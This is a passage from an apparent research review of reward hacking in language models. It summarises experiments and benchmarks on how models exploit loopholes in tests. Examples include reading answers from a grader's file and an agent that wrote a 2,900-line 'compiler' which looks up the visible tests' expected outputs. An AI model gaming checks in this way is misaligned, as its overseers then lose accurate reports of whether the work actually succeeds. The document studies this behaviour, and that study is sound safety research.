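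The theorem gives equal weight to every rearrangement, but designers do not choose rewards at random, so it does not establish that any particular reward leads to bad behaviour. A carefully designed reward could be one of the minority that favour A. For a proxy, the result is most worrying when a learner can reach far more bad outcomes than good ones and the proxy contains little information about which outcomes are good. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers a similar situation but assumes that the agent maximizes exactly. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a process may be retargetable only over immediate actions, not final outcomes, which seems less worrying.

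### Training pressure in recent experiments

Recent experiments have measured how reward hacking changes as training continues. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems whose tests had loopholes. Across 325 training runs, they recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploited a loophole.

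The initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%, which is also possible in the simple model above. With the same starting model, the onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. Sampling more answers made the onset earlier. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce a hack that appears in the sample. If one answer in a thousand is a hack, a sample of 16 includes at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a sample of 64 does 6.2% of the time.

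Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct answers, hacks and other answers for each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight ways of training the larger one. The typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs with the same settings. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, which let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over. These results depend on the details of the learner, whereas a hackability theorem would give the same result for every order of the problems.

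Hacking learned on one task can also carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on example solutions, then with reinforcement learning in an environment with loopholes, and tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked 4% of the time before any of this training and 41% afterwards. Qwen3-8B hacked 3% of the time after training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

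In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen3 models do not easily transfer hacking from one problem to another. In their experiments with supervised training, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models transferred it much more readily. Whether a bounded learner exploits a loophole in its reward therefore depends partly on which behaviours it already tends to try and how widely it generalizes them.

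### Capability, difficulty and search

Stronger models do not necessarily hack more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks, such as analysing server logs or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts, such as reading the answers in a file meant for the grader. Hard versions of the tasks required more work but had the same shortcuts.

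| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks but had very different exploit rates. The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, have the same architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used only reinforcement learning. The large gap between their exploit rates suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but Thaman notes that the later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

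All 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often than the standard ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that hacking in text-based games rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models tested. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models kept their memory between games, those that had hacked once tended to do so again. In the simple policy-gradient model, a harder task lowers the reward for honest work, which makes training favour hacking sooner. But these experiments tested models after training, so the results may instead reflect how a model chooses between an easy shortcut and a long honest solution.

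Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied 30 larger programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The coding agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined features. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones and so had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

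This gap includes ordinary mistakes as well as cheating. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to make the features work together also has a positive gap. Weaker models may therefore have larger gaps because they are worse programmers.

The most direct evidence on bounded search comes from giving the same agents more attempts to improve their programs. Zhao and colleagues compared a search that branches from the best program so far, one that keeps revising the latest version, and one that revises step by step but keeps the highest-scoring version. Under all three, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the largest gaps often grew as it went on. The best strategy depended on the agent. The branching search had the highest pass rate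 on the hidden tests with OpenAI's Codex, but the largest gap with the open-source agent OpenCode.
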